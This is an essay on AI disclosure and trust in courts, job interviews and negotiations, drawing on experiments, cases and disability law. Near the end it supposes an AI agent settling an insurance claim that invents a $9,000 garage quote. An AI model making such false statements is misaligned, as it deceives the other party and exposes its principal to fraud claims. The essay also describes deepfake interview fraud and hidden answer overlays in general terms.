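People do somewhat better with voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned the voices of 220 Americans using ElevenLabs, the company that made Jennifer Wexton's AI voice. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener said yes to 83% of the pairs that combined a real clip with a clone of the same speaker, but to only 11% of the pairs from two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't simply saying yes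 to everything.

Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether the voice was real. They correctly labelled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. A court that hears a witness by telephone therefore can't treat a familiar voice as good proof of who is on the line.

The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. Barrington and colleagues suggest that someone who suspects a fake caller should ask open questions and keep the conversation going, much as a cross-examiner already does. But their listeners were trying to catch fakes, while a judge is trying to follow the evidence and may pay little attention to whether the voice is natural.

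Newer evidence suggests that better fakes have also harmed people who speak for themselves. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) analysed 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. Compared with a 2021 version of the game, players' accuracy on fake clips barely changed (from 72.9% to 71.2%), but their accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The researchers conclude that people have become more sceptical of real speech.

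Their figures support only part of that conclusion. Players also became worse at telling real clips from fakes. More suspicion alone would have led them to catch more fakes as well as reject more real clips, but the gap between the share of fakes they called fake and the share of real clips they called fake shrank from about 46 percentage points to 35. If half the clips had been fake, the share they called fake would have risen only from 50% to about 54%, so suspicion grew much less than the headline suggests. The comparison is also limited because players chose to take part and the real clips came from different collections in the two years. Still, players took real speech for fake over a third of the time in the later year, which matters to anyone offering a court a genuine recording, whatever the cause.

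How well people spot deepfake videos depends heavily on the clips. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people recognised 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones, and felt equally confident about both. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), viewers mistook 20% to 32% of the fakes for real videos, depending on the kind of video. Still photographs are harder to judge. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of realistic fake faces and notes that in many of them untrained people did little better than chance.

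All these viewers and listeners judged recordings, so the results don't give an error rate for live hearings, where having to react to questions can expose a clumsy fake. But Barrington and colleagues also cite a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. One fraud doesn't establish how often people fall for live fakes, but it shows that a video call doesn't guarantee who is speaking.

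The detection experiments strengthen the case for requiring whoever arranges synthetic speech to disclose it, but they don't show whether listeners will treat that person fairly afterward.

### The cost of admitting it

Speakers who admit to using AI usually lose some trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann at the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and disclosing AI use lowered trust in every experiment (Ober 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The experiments also included a job applicant who admitted using AI for a cover letter.

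Trust still fell when the researchers softened the disclosure by saying, for example, that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it. It fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. According to a University of Arizona article, the participants included legal analysts and hiring managers, so the loss of trust isn't limited to students and crowdworkers.

Trust dropped further when someone else revealed a person's AI use, for example after running a detector, than when the person admitted it. Schilke called being exposed "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

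That comparison is a good reason to disclose AI use, provided exposure is likely. Suppose that a speaker loses twice as much trust through exposure as through disclosure. Someone who cares only about being trusted would then do better on average by keeping quiet if the chance of exposure was below one half. Zhu and Molnar's participants rarely suspected anything, so many speakers can expect not to be found out. An unenforced disclosure rule would then reduce trust only in the honest people who follow it. Schilke and Reimann make the same point in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) and recommend robust enforcement wherever disclosure is mandatory.

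They also try to explain the penalty in their 2026 paper. In its main experiment, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Average trust in him was 2.38 in that group and 2.81 in the other, a moderate difference. The people who saw the disclosure also found his way of working less typical and thought he was less authentic and less committed to his job.

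Schilke and Reimann argue that people first become wary because a practice is unusual, and only then ask whether the person is making an effort and is sincere. If so, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes ordinary. The experiment can't establish this order, because participants gave all their ratings in one sitting. Its task was also a letter of dismissal, which many people would want a human to write however common AI became. But the general prediction is plausible, and it would mean that a disclosure rule harms honest speakers less each year.

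### Prejudice or information

Trusting a speaker less for using AI can be reasonable. A cover letter written entirely by a chatbot is poor evidence of how well the applicant writes, so an employer who learns of the chatbot has good reason to think less of the applicant's writing. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, the participants who were told nothing about AI mistakenly credited Alex with a chatbot's eloquence. But one participant who knew about the AI wrote that Alex seemed "lazy and insincere", which goes well beyond the evidence, since Alex might be dyslexic or writing in a third language.

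A fair listener would also mind light use less than heavy use. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when AI had only proofread the work, which looks like prejudice. In other studies, people judged light use less harshly. Zhu and Molnar describe an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere if AI had helped to write it, but objected less if AI had only translated it or corrected its grammar. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) summarises a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers rated research abstracts. They rated abstracts highest for clarity when they believed a person had written them and AI had edited them, and lowest for quality and trust when they believed AI had written them entirely.

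If listeners can make that distinction, they need to know what the AI did. A judge who hears "I used AI" may imagine the worst, whereas "this software reads out what I type" rules out most of what the judge might worry about. More detail doesn't always help, though. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a small experiment with 40 news readers, some disclosures lowered trust and others did not, depending partly on how detailed they were. A speaker should state the AI's role in one sentence and leave out the technical description unless someone asks.

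The penalty also varies with the reader and the setting. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that disclosure lowered trust in the author among 261 readers, but less so among those who understood AI well. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews studies with similar results for news but mixed results for advertising. All the experiments it covers used American, British or Dutch participants.

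*LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not it carried an AI label, but thought the person behind a labelled text less qualified and less hard-working. An AI label should therefore weaken a legal argument only slightly but do more harm to testimony, where the court is deciding whether to believe the person. This is a problem for disclosure rules, because courts most need to know about AI use by witnesses.

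### Suspicion that spreads

The first good evidence that suspicion can spread to people who haven't used AI came from a 2019 study of Airbnb hosts by Maurice Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues. In the first of three experiments, 389 people rated the trustworthiness of ten hosts from their profiles. Half believed that AI had written every profile, and half believed that the hosts had. The average rating was 66.6 out of 100 in both groups.

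The second experiment used the same profiles, but the researchers told participants that AI had written some of them, without saying which. This time, participants trusted a host less the more they suspected that AI had written the host's profile. The third experiment, with 208 people, used 30 new profiles that other readers had already sorted by whether they sounded like AI or like a human. When participants believed that the hosts had written all the profiles themselves, they trusted hosts whose profiles sounded like AI slightly more than the others. Those hosts lost that advantage when participants thought AI had written some of the profiles, and labelling their profiles as AI-generated seemed to reduce trust in them slightly further.

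The researchers named this the replicant effect, after the artificial people in the film *Blade Runner*. The hosts had written every profile themselves, and only those who happened to sound like a machine lost trust. "Distrust of everyone" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what happened. Many of the hosts who fell under suspicion could not have known that their style was a problem.

Zhu and Molnar's participants saw only one email, so they couldn't compare Alex with anyone else, but a mere mention of AI still lowered their opinion of Alex. Similarly, if a judge tells jurors that some of the evidence in modern trials comes from AI, they may become a little more suspicious of every recording without learning anything about the ones in front of them. A statement about a particular exhibit helps them assess that exhibit.

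Accurate labels on AI material can also help people who didn't use AI, because a missing label becomes a reason to believe them. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* describes a similar finding by Akpinar and colleagues. Readers speculated about where an abstract came from when it carried no statement about AI. Including a statement ended the speculation and made the abstract seem more trustworthy. But a missing label reassures people only if they think most AI users obey the labeling rule.

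The first Airbnb experiment suggests another way to avoid the penalty. When AI had supposedly written every profile, participants couldn't use that to distinguish between hosts, and they ignored it. This is a further reason to let everyone in court use captions and text-to-speech. However, the imaginary website had supplied the AI to its hosts, whereas Alex had chosen to use a chatbot, which may be why people penalized Alex and not the hosts. A tool that the court provides would be more like the website's.

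### Witnesses who use devices, helpers and video links

Jurors may distrust a speaking device even when they know what it is. *Expert Witness Testimony and Adaptive Speech Devices* (Grimsley, Sebetan and Stein, 2021) compared a video of an expert witness speaking naturally with one of an expert testifying through a speech-generating device. Participants rated the expert with the device as less credible overall, less trustworthy and less knowledgeable. Answers about lawyers' attitudes also favoured the expert who spoke naturally. The study used only one video of each kind, so other differences between the two performances may explain part of the result. A modern voice clone sounds more natural and might reduce the loss of credibility, but it might also make jurors wonder what else the software is doing.

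People with atypical speech face similar doubts when they speak without a device. *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer* reviews research in which listeners found hesitant witnesses less credible than fluent ones. Listeners also often gave lower ratings to people with autism, an intellectual disability or a language disorder, even when they remembered events accurately. A witness with a speech disability may therefore lose credibility with or without the device, so it would be wrong to judge the device's effect on credibility by comparing that witness with a fluent one.

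Video links are another example of an aid that can apparently improve evidence while making it less persuasive. Smethurst and Collins (2019), in *Mock Jury Perceptions of Vulnerable Defendants Assisted in Court by Intermediaries*, describe a 1998 experiment in which Goodman and colleagues had children take part in a play session and later testify about it, either in court or by live link. The children on the link were calmer, more accurate and harder to mislead, but jurors found them less believable than the children in court.

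Listeners have responded better to speakers with human helpers. In an experiment by Smethurst and Collins, mock jurors viewed a vulnerable defendant more favourably when an intermediary assisted the defendant. In an earlier study, Collins and others showed 100 potential jurors a mock cross-examination of a child. The jurors rated the child as more truthful, accurate and confident when an intermediary took part.

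A mock judge in that study told the jurors what the intermediary was for, and the researchers think this is why they didn't become suspicious of how well the child communicated. That is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it, because it compared children with and without an intermediary and didn't vary whether jurors heard the judge's explanation. Separate support comes from Byrd's finding that speakers who mention a stutter can make a better impression. Neither result shows that jurors would be as accepting of a machine, which they might suspect of writing the answers.

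A better test could adapt the design of *Mock Juror Perceptions of Child Witnesses on the Autism Spectrum*, which varied whether jurors learned of a child's diagnosis and whether they received information about autism. Researchers could play jurors the same testimony in an AI voice and tell some nothing, some that the voice is synthetic, and others that a disabled witness typed every word. If the last explanation removes the penalty, courts should give it. If it only makes jurors feel sorry for the witness, the other side could fairly object.

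Research on interpreters shows that changes in wording can affect how listeners judge a speaker even when nobody is suspicious. In a study described in *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), Susan Berk-Seligson played mock jurors recordings of Spanish testimony with different English interpretations. Jurors found the witness more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy when the interpreter kept the witness's polite forms of address than when the interpreter left them out, although the facts in the testimony were the same. An AI tool that makes a witness sound more courteous or fluent could therefore help that witness's case without changing the facts, and jurors who don't know about the tool can't allow for it.

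### From volunteers to judges

Most participants in the trust experiments formed a quick opinion of a stranger, often an imaginary one, and nothing depended on their answer. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that their results may not apply to people who know each other better. A judge may listen to a witness for hours, ask questions, compare the answers with documents and give written reasons that a higher court can review. These differences are good reasons to expect a smaller penalty in a long trial.

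The trust experiments also measured something different from what a court decides. In the warehouse study, for instance, participants said whether they would be comfortable giving the managing director an important task without being able to monitor him. A judge can be unimpressed by someone and still rule in their favour. Judge Rosenstengel said that Tom Applewhite's use of AI hadn't affected her ruling.

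However, trained judges can still be influenced by how a person appears before them. In 1999, Cook County, which includes Chicago, moved most of its bail hearings for serious crimes to closed-circuit television. Diamond and colleagues reported in 2010 that average bail then rose by 51% for the offences affected, with no significant change for offences whose hearings stayed in person. The hearings were extremely short and the equipment was poor, so the result applies more to rushed decisions than to long trials. But many self-represented litigants also get only a few minutes with a judge.

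Judge Lang responded warmly to the labelled video of Christopher Pelkey. An avatar with a dead man's face can make listeners less cautious, even when it is labelled. The experiments on disclosure mostly measure how much trust a speaker loses, so a court relying on them alone might assume that a label always makes people more cautious. One sentencing hearing cannot show how common the opposite effect is, but it is a reason to test how listeners respond to what a labelled avatar says, as well as whether they trust the person who made it.

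Judges also see some litigants who use AI and others who don't, the same mix that produced the replicant effect. After so many invented cases, they have good reason to be wary of citations, but it would be unfair to extend that wariness to a litigant whose software only reads aloud. When a litigant discloses a speech aid, the judge could say on the record what it does and that its use is no reason to doubt the speaker.

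## Job interviews

Unlike a judge, who usually has to give reasons for disbelieving a witness, an employer who distrusts a candidate can hire someone else without explaining why. A candidate who admits to using AI and is rejected may therefore never learn whether the admission was the reason. Whether candidates should have to take that risk depends on what the interview tests.

Some interviews test what a person can do unaided. A hospital that interviews a dietitian wants to know how she would answer a patient's unexpected question. If software writes her answers, the hospital doesn't find out, even if she admits to using it.

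Other interviews test work that the candidate would do with AI. A programmer who will use a coding assistant every day can show their ability better by using one in the interview. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, a review of engineering interviews, suggests that the interviewer can then assess how the candidate breaks down a problem, checks the output and fixes mistakes. Asking candidates about their decisions helps show whether they or the AI did the reasoning. A duty to disclose the AI would add nothing in these interviews, because everyone already knows about it.

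An interview may also be mainly a way to check who the candidate is and whether they would suit the team. The interviewer cannot confirm the candidate's identity from an altered face, or judge their fit from a chatbot's account of why they want the job. A synthetic voice does not necessarily prevent either, because someone who speaks through a device can still show a passport and hold a real conversation.

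Many interviews mix these purposes, and candidates can't easily tell which one a question serves. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) cites a survey of 32 people involved in recruiting software engineers. Most of their organisations had not adapted their evaluations to AI coding tools, and the respondents disagreed about whether to allow the tools. A candidate who wrongly assumes a tool is acceptable may therefore be making an honest mistake.

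### Fed answers, altered voices and stand-ins

Recruiters worry most about candidates getting AI help during the interview. Built In, a technology jobs site, describes apps that show the candidate each answer on a phone, a second monitor or a translucent overlay. Some overlays stay invisible when the candidate shares their screen, which has no obvious use if the interviewer has agreed to the software.

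In March 2026, a British tribunal struck a dietitian off the register over an online job interview she had given two years earlier. She was alleged to have dishonestly used "artificial intelligence or other assistive technology" to answer questions (HCPTS, *Aiwanehi Sandra Aigbokhaevbo*, 2026). Caulfield and Harris (2026), in *Healthcare worker struck off for AI cheating in Guildford hospital interview*, report that she had applied for an entry-level cancer care role and soon seemed hesitant and confused in the interview. She said she had been looking at her router, not reading, but the panel did not believe her. According to The Guildford Dragon, the panel found that she had cheated and then made things worse with further lies.

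The penalty was therefore for more than using AI, as is usually the case when courts punish lawyers over false citations. The finding of dishonesty also matters because "assistive technology" could describe a speech device. Hesitation and eye movements alone would be weak evidence of cheating, since nervous candidates also pause and look away.

Software can also change how a candidate looks or sounds. *AI Deepfake Scammers Infiltrating The Hiring Processes At Alarming Rates, Gartner Reports* (Ascott, 2025) describes a candidate called Ivan who seemed perfect for a senior engineering job. Pindrop, a voice authentication company, found that he was using deepfake software to fabricate his appearance on video.

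Accent conversion is harder to judge. The software changes a speaker's accent in real time without changing the words, and some call centres already give it to their staff. If an applicant to one of those call centres uses it in the interview, the employer hears what customers would hear. If the job involves speaking to people face to face, the software could mislead the employer about how easily customers would understand the applicant. But American employers may generally count an accent against someone only if it materially interferes with the work, and a general duty to disclose accent conversion would draw attention to where candidates come from. Candidates should have to disclose using it only if the employer has said they are assessing unaided speech.

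No reliable figure exists for how common any of this is, and most of the available numbers come from companies with something to sell:

- **Stand-ins:** In a survey by the consultancy Gartner, 6% of 3,000 candidates admitted either posing as someone else in an interview or having someone pose as them. The figure, from Gartner's *Just 26% of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* (2025), does not separate the two or show how many used AI to do it.
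- **Secret AI use:** Built In cites a survey by Blind, an anonymous networking app for professionals, in which 20% of American workers said they had secretly used AI during job interviews.
- **Suspected cheating:** Fabric, which sells AI hiring software, flagged 38.5% of candidates in 19,368 interviews on its own platform. The rate was 48% for technical jobs and 12% for sales.

Fabric's figure is for suspected rather than proven cases. The company also says that 61% of the candidates it flagged scored well enough to pass. That is alarming if the flags are right, but it would also be expected if the system often mistakes strong candidates for cheats.

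*Four Years of GenAI* (2026) reports a survey in which only 27% of hiring practitioners were very or extremely confident that they could tell AI-assisted work from a candidate's own skill. Those who assessed candidates effectively did so mostly by keeping the interview interactive and asking people to explain their work. This makes it harder for candidates to read answers from a screen, and it doesn't rely on them to disclose that they are doing so.

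### Borrowed identities

When a stand-in takes the interview, the employer can end up hiring someone it doesn't know. American prosecutors have pursued a series of schemes in which North Korean IT workers obtained remote jobs under other people's names. In one of the largest, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang helped such workers get jobs at more than 100 American companies, using the stolen identities of at least 80 people. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* puts the scheme's revenue at more than $5 million. The two men received prison sentences of 108 and 92 months, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

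In a separate case, three defendants let overseas workers apply for jobs in their names. According to the Justice Department, the scheme got the workers through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. The employers sent laptops to the defendants, who installed unauthorised software on them.

A duty to disclose AI would not have stopped these schemes or the fake videos in *Mendones*, and people can lend someone their name without using AI. Employers need to check identity, and the fingerprinting shows that a single check is not enough. Someone also has to confirm that the person who passed the check is the one who does the work.

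The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Cisco and Google have brought back in-person interviews to verify who candidates are. In-person interviews prevent candidates from using deepfakes and make hidden prompts much harder to use. They don't stop a stand-in who attends the interview and then hands the job to someone else, and they are expensive for candidates who live far away or find travel difficult. An employer could interview only finalists in person and check the same identity document against the person's face at the interview and on the first day of work.

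### What employers tell candidates

Employers' published rules on AI differ widely. In February 2025, 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications* reported that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, required applicants to agree not to use AI assistants when applying. The company told Fortune (2025) that it wanted to assess "people's genuine interest and motivations".

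Anthropic relaxed the ban that July. *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) lets candidates use Claude to refine an application after writing the first draft themselves, and to practise for interviews. Unless told otherwise, they may not use it for take-home tests or in live interviews, where the company wants to see how they "think through problems in real time".

The revised policy lets candidates use AI to polish their applications but generally forbids live AI assistance. The company doesn't ask candidates to declare the polishing, and doesn't need to, because it has already told everyone that it's allowed.

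The "no AI assistance" rule for live interviews has the same weakness as Judge Rosenstengel's ban, because it could prohibit captions or a synthetic voice. But under the policy, candidates who need an accommodation should ask early.

Other employers treat AI use differently. In June 2025, the design software company Canva announced that it expected engineering candidates to use AI tools in technical interviews. Nova Scotia Pension screens candidates by video before meeting them in person, and its recruiters encountered AI-assisted answers so often that they now raise the subject themselves, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Are your job candidates using AI in video interviews?* An engineer who applied to both Anthropic and Canva could break one company's rules by doing what the other wanted, so employers can't fairly expect candidates to know what is normal.

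### What the Americans with Disabilities Act allows

An employer that asks whether an applicant uses AI may learn that the applicant has a disability. Title I of the ADA limits what employers can ask. It covers private employers with at least 15 employees, as well as state and local governments.

Before offering someone a job, an employer may not ask questions that are likely to reveal a disability. It may ask whether the candidate can do particular tasks and may ask all candidates to demonstrate them. EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1995), from the federal agency that enforces Title I, explains that Congress wanted employers to judge candidates' qualifications before learning about their health. After making a conditional offer, the employer may ask medical questions if it asks them of everyone entering that type of job.

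The employer must also provide reasonable accommodation during hiring unless this would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. It may ask candidates in advance whether they need any, and may request reasonable documentation if the need isn't obvious. If several accommodations would work, the employer may choose among them, according to EEOC's *Job Applicants and the ADA*. A state court under Title II, by contrast, must give primary consideration to the aid the person prefers.

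The same document's most useful rule for AI is that an employer must give a test in a form that doesn't require the candidate's impaired skill, unless the test is meant to measure that skill. For example, a candidate with dyslexia can have a marketing test read aloud, but not a proofreading test.

Suppose an accountant who stutters types her answers in a video interview and a synthetic voice reads them out. The interview is meant to test her knowledge of accounting, not her speaking, so the voice removes an obstacle without answering any questions for her. Software that suggested how to treat a lease in the accounts would supply the knowledge being tested.

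If an employer has banned AI from interviews, an applicant who speaks through an AI voice must ask for an exception. She must say that she needs a change because of a medical condition, and the employer may ask for documentation. The employer could offer her a written interview instead, and if that met her needs, she could not insist on using the AI voice.

If the employer has no rule about AI, a candidate who stutters and has software read out her typed answers doesn't have to mention her stutter. The ADA requires candidates to disclose a disability only if they need an accommodation for the application process, according to the EEOC's *Hearing Disabilities in the Workplace and the Americans with Disabilities Act*. The Act doesn't require her to announce the synthetic voice either, but she would be wise to do so. A recruiter quoted in BioSpace's *Posers and Pretenders* says that a brief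 pause followed by a perfect answer is the sign of a candidate reading from a chatbot, and someone who types for 20 seconds and then plays a fluent sentence fits that description. She could say, "I type my answers and this software reads them out," without mentioning her health.

Under the 1995 guidance, an employer's question is not disability-related if it has many possible answers and only some of them would reveal a disability. "Is any software suggesting your answers?" should easily meet this test, since people with and without disabilities use such software. "Do you need a device to speak?" is much closer to asking whether someone uses a hearing aid, which the EEOC says an employer may not do before making an offer. The guidance predates AI voices, so this is an inference, but it suggests that employers, like courts, should ask what the software does, not why someone needs it.

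She must answer the permitted question truthfully. If her speech software also completes her sentences, answering "no" would be misleading, and she should say that it predicts words. The employer could then ask her to turn prediction off for technical questions or to explain how she reached an answer.

The case is harder if the job is telephone sales, because the employer may then legitimately assess how she communicates with customers. But if she could use the software at work, a demonstration with it is better evidence of how she would do the job than her unaided speech. Her unaided speech in an interview may be a poor guide even for a job that involves a lot of conversation. The National Stuttering Association warns employers that interviews are among the most stressful speaking situations, and that how someone stutters in one doesn't reflect how they will communicate day to day.

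If a candidate tells the employer about her stutter, the employer must keep that information confidential and store it apart from her ordinary personnel file. The employer may share it with people involved in the hiring decision who need to know. The recruiter could tell the interviewer that approved software will read out the candidate's typed answers, without mentioning a diagnosis.

These protections matter because telling an employer that someone else is speaking for the applicant can end an application at once. The Employer Handbook's *When a 30-Second Recruiting Call Becomes Direct Evidence of ADA Discrimination* describes a deaf truck driver who called a company through a sign-language interpreter. When the interpreter explained the arrangement, the recruiter allegedly replied, "we cannot accept that over here," and hung up, then hung up again when the driver called back. A federal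 court in North Carolina let the case proceed even though the driver had never formally applied.

In another case, the EEOC alleged that Damar Services, an Indiana company, turned down a deaf applicant after a phone interview, asked prohibited medical questions and required applicants to communicate verbally. Insurance Journal's *Indiana Residential Services Provider to Pay $65K Over Discrimination Suit* (2026) reports that the company settled, more than three years after the March 2023 interview.

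### When the interviewer is an AI

Employers use AI in interviews too. *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (Mearian, 2025) cites a survey by TestGorilla, a company that sells hiring tests, in which 21% of American organisations used generative AI to conduct at least their initial interviews. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 254 candidates, only 31% said the employer had told them in advance about an AI interview, and only 30% were open to one.

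The best evidence on job interviews conducted by AI comes from a field experiment in the Philippines, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025). It covered about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. A recruitment firm randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice called Anna or a choice between the two. Anna immediately disclosed that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. Human recruiters made every decision after reviewing the interview and a standardised test.

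Applicants assigned to Anna, the AI interviewer, received job offers in 9.73% of cases, compared with 8.70% for those assigned to a person, an increase of 12%. They were also 17% more likely to be hired and stay for at least a month, so the recruiters were probably not just being lenient. The recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews. In their revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the hired workers did not decline.

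When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI, far more than Gartner's survey would suggest. The design may have raised that figure, because Anna called applicants who hadn't chosen in time, explained how it worked and then asked whether they wanted to continue with it or speak to a person. The result may also not apply to other jobs. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of work.

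The experiment shows that an employer can disclose an AI interviewer and still hire successfully. It doesn't measure the effect of disclosure, because Anna always disclosed being an AI. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Not telling them might have raised the completion rate, but only by denying them a decision they evidently cared about.

Legal duties to tell candidates about the use of AI are patchy. Illinois's video interview law applies when an employer asks applicants to record videos and analyses them with AI. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, the employer must notify applicants before the interview, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and obtain their consent. The law would not cover Anna because it spoke to applicants by phone.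 According to J. J. Keller Compliance Network, a newer and wider duty in the state's Human Rights Act requires employers to notify applicants when they use AI in employment-related decisions, although the state was still expected to write the detailed rules.

New York City requires employers to give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using certain automated tools to assess them. The law covers tools whose score or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgement, so it might not cover an AI that only asks questions. Since January 2026, employers in Ontario with 25 or more employees have had to disclose in public job advertisements any use of AI to screen, assess or select applicants. The European Union's rule on systems that interact with people fits Anna best because it applies to the conversation itself, regardless of who makes the hiring decision.

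Disclosing the use of AI would not alone have solved the problem alleged in a complaint against Intuit, an American financial software company. A deaf Indigenous employee applied for a promotion in a process that used HireVue's video interview platform. HR Dive reports that the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado filed the complaint with state and federal agencies in March 2025, alleging that the platform performs worse for deaf and non-white speakers. According to Law and the Workplace (2025), the complaint says Intuit refused her request for human-generated captions, turned her down and sent her automated feedback advising her to "practice active listening".

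These are allegations, and HireVue has denied that the interview used an AI assessment. A clear notice beforehand would have settled whether it did, but the employee mainly needed captions, which she had asked for. EEOC's *Informal Discussion Letter* (2018), which is staff advice and not an official opinion, explains that an employer using digital interviews must provide a reasonable accommodation on request or interview the person another way, unless it can show undue hardship.

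### Should disclosure bind both sides?

Some candidates feel entitled to use AI to answer when an employer uses AI to interview them. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of AI interviews based on applicants' accounts and Reddit comments, found people using chatbots to write their answers and even AI voices to deliver them. One commenter advised others to "just let AI talk to AI".

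It is unfair for an employer to conceal its own AI while requiring candidates to disclose theirs, but a candidate who hides AI use in return doesn't fix that. If both sides secretly let software speak for them, the employer learns little about the candidate, and an honest applicant may lose the job to someone with a better chatbot.

Employers and candidates also need disclosure for different reasons. An employer needs to know whether an answer shows the candidate's ability, while a candidate needs to know who or what will assess them so that they can decide whether to request an accommodation or take part at all. Identical duties would burden candidates more. An employer can inform thousands of people with one sentence and lose little, but a candidate who discloses may lose the interviewer's trust or reveal a disability.

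Employers can object that explaining an AI interviewer helps people game it. Applicants in the Reddit study already stuffed their answers with keywords and smiled at the camera, hoping the software would rate them higher. The Illinois law sensibly requires employers to disclose only the general types of characteristics that the AI evaluates. An employer could say that the AI assesses customer service experience without publishing the scoring formula.

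The employer should therefore disclose first, because it writes the rules and knows what it wants to test. It should always disclose its own AI and say what candidates may use. Candidates should then have to disclose any other tool that supplies their answers or disguises who they are. Even if the employer states no rule, they should disclose live assistance. An invitation might explain that an AI will ask the questions, that a person will make the decision, and that candidates may use captions and speech software but nothing that suggests answers. The accountant could accept that invitation without telling anyone that she stutters.

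## Negotiations and settlement talks

If the accountant gets the job, she and her employer will negotiate her salary, and neither will expect the other to be frank. She doesn't have to say that she would accept $5,000 less, or that a sister who works in recruitment told her what to ask for. It is hard to see why she should have to mention that a chatbot gave her the same advice.

A general duty to disclose AI use is hardest to justify in negotiation, because the law already lets each side hide so much. Someone buying a car also doesn't need the seller to haggle without help. Disclosure can also reveal the seller's position. A buyer who learns which chatbot suggested the asking price could describe the car to the same chatbot and get a fair idea of how far the seller will lower the price.

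Any duty to disclose therefore has to rest on what negotiators already owe each other. American lawyers have unusually detailed rules on this.

### Bluffs and false statements

Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to anyone other than the client. It also requires them to reveal a material fact when silence would help a client commit a crime or fraud, unless their duty of confidentiality prevents it. Under the official comments in Kansas Courts' *Transactions with Persons other than Clients*, lawyers otherwise generally have no duty to tell an opponent relevant facts, and a party's estimate of a price, or of what settlement it would accept, ordinarily doesn't count as a statement of material fact. The comments in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota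 Court Rules* add that half-truths and misleading omissions can count as false statements.

The ABA's ethics committee applied the rule to negotiation in April 2006, in an opinion summarised in Resolution Systems Institute's *Formal Opinion 06-439*. Lawyers may engage in "puffing", such as understating a client's willingness to make concessions or exaggerating the strengths of a case. But an employer's lawyer can't tell a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee, knowing that it would cost $20, an example from the opinion described in The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024). State bars have punished lawyers for lying about insurance limits and for settling a case without revealing that the client had died, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

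Lawyers may mislead each other about the lowest sum a client would take, even though few facts matter more to an opponent. This is allowed because everyone expects it and discounts what they hear. By contrast, a union expects the cost figure it is given to be true. People still misjudge what is allowed. Todd, writing for the D.C. Bar, cites a study in which many respondents couldn't identify a material fact in a negotiation or recognise an omission as a misrepresentation.

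The rule does not require a lawyer to disclose that AI is involved. The comments let a lawyer conceal who the client is, unless that would be fraud, so a developer buying up a street can stay anonymous to keep the owners from raising their prices. If a buyer may hide which company will own the house, it can presumably also hide that software drafted the offer. But that permission concerns who benefits from the deal, whereas a seller who thinks an AI agent called Maria is a person is mistaken about who is answering her.

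### Lawyers' agents, drafted messages and denials

Suppose a lawyer lets an AI agent settle a car insurance claim by email, and the agent writes that a garage has quoted $9,000 for repairs when no garage has quoted anything. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* explains that a specific, verifiable false claim goes beyond permissible posturing, and that the rule requires actual knowledge. A lawyer who never read the email didn't know about the false claim, so may be safer under Rule 4.1 than one who read it.

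Other rules close much of this gap. Lawyers must supervise their assistants, and the ABA advised in 2024 that this duty extends to generative AI. Under the Kansas comments, a lawyer who later reads the email and relies on the quote, knowing it is false, makes a misrepresentation. Telling the insurer that an AI wrote the email would not have corrected the quote, but the insurer can often undo a settlement that rests on a material false statement, even an innocent one.

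An AI that drafts messages for a party to read and send is closer to a ghostwriter, because the party adopts the words and has to stand by them. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reports lawyers' complaints that AI gives clients unrealistic expectations, introduces bad or irrelevant case law and makes clients second-guess their lawyers. These problems can obstruct a settlement, but the chatbot matters most to the client's own lawyer, who can correct its advice if told about it. Disclosure to the opponent would mainly reveal that the client is badly advised, which clients have always been free to hide.

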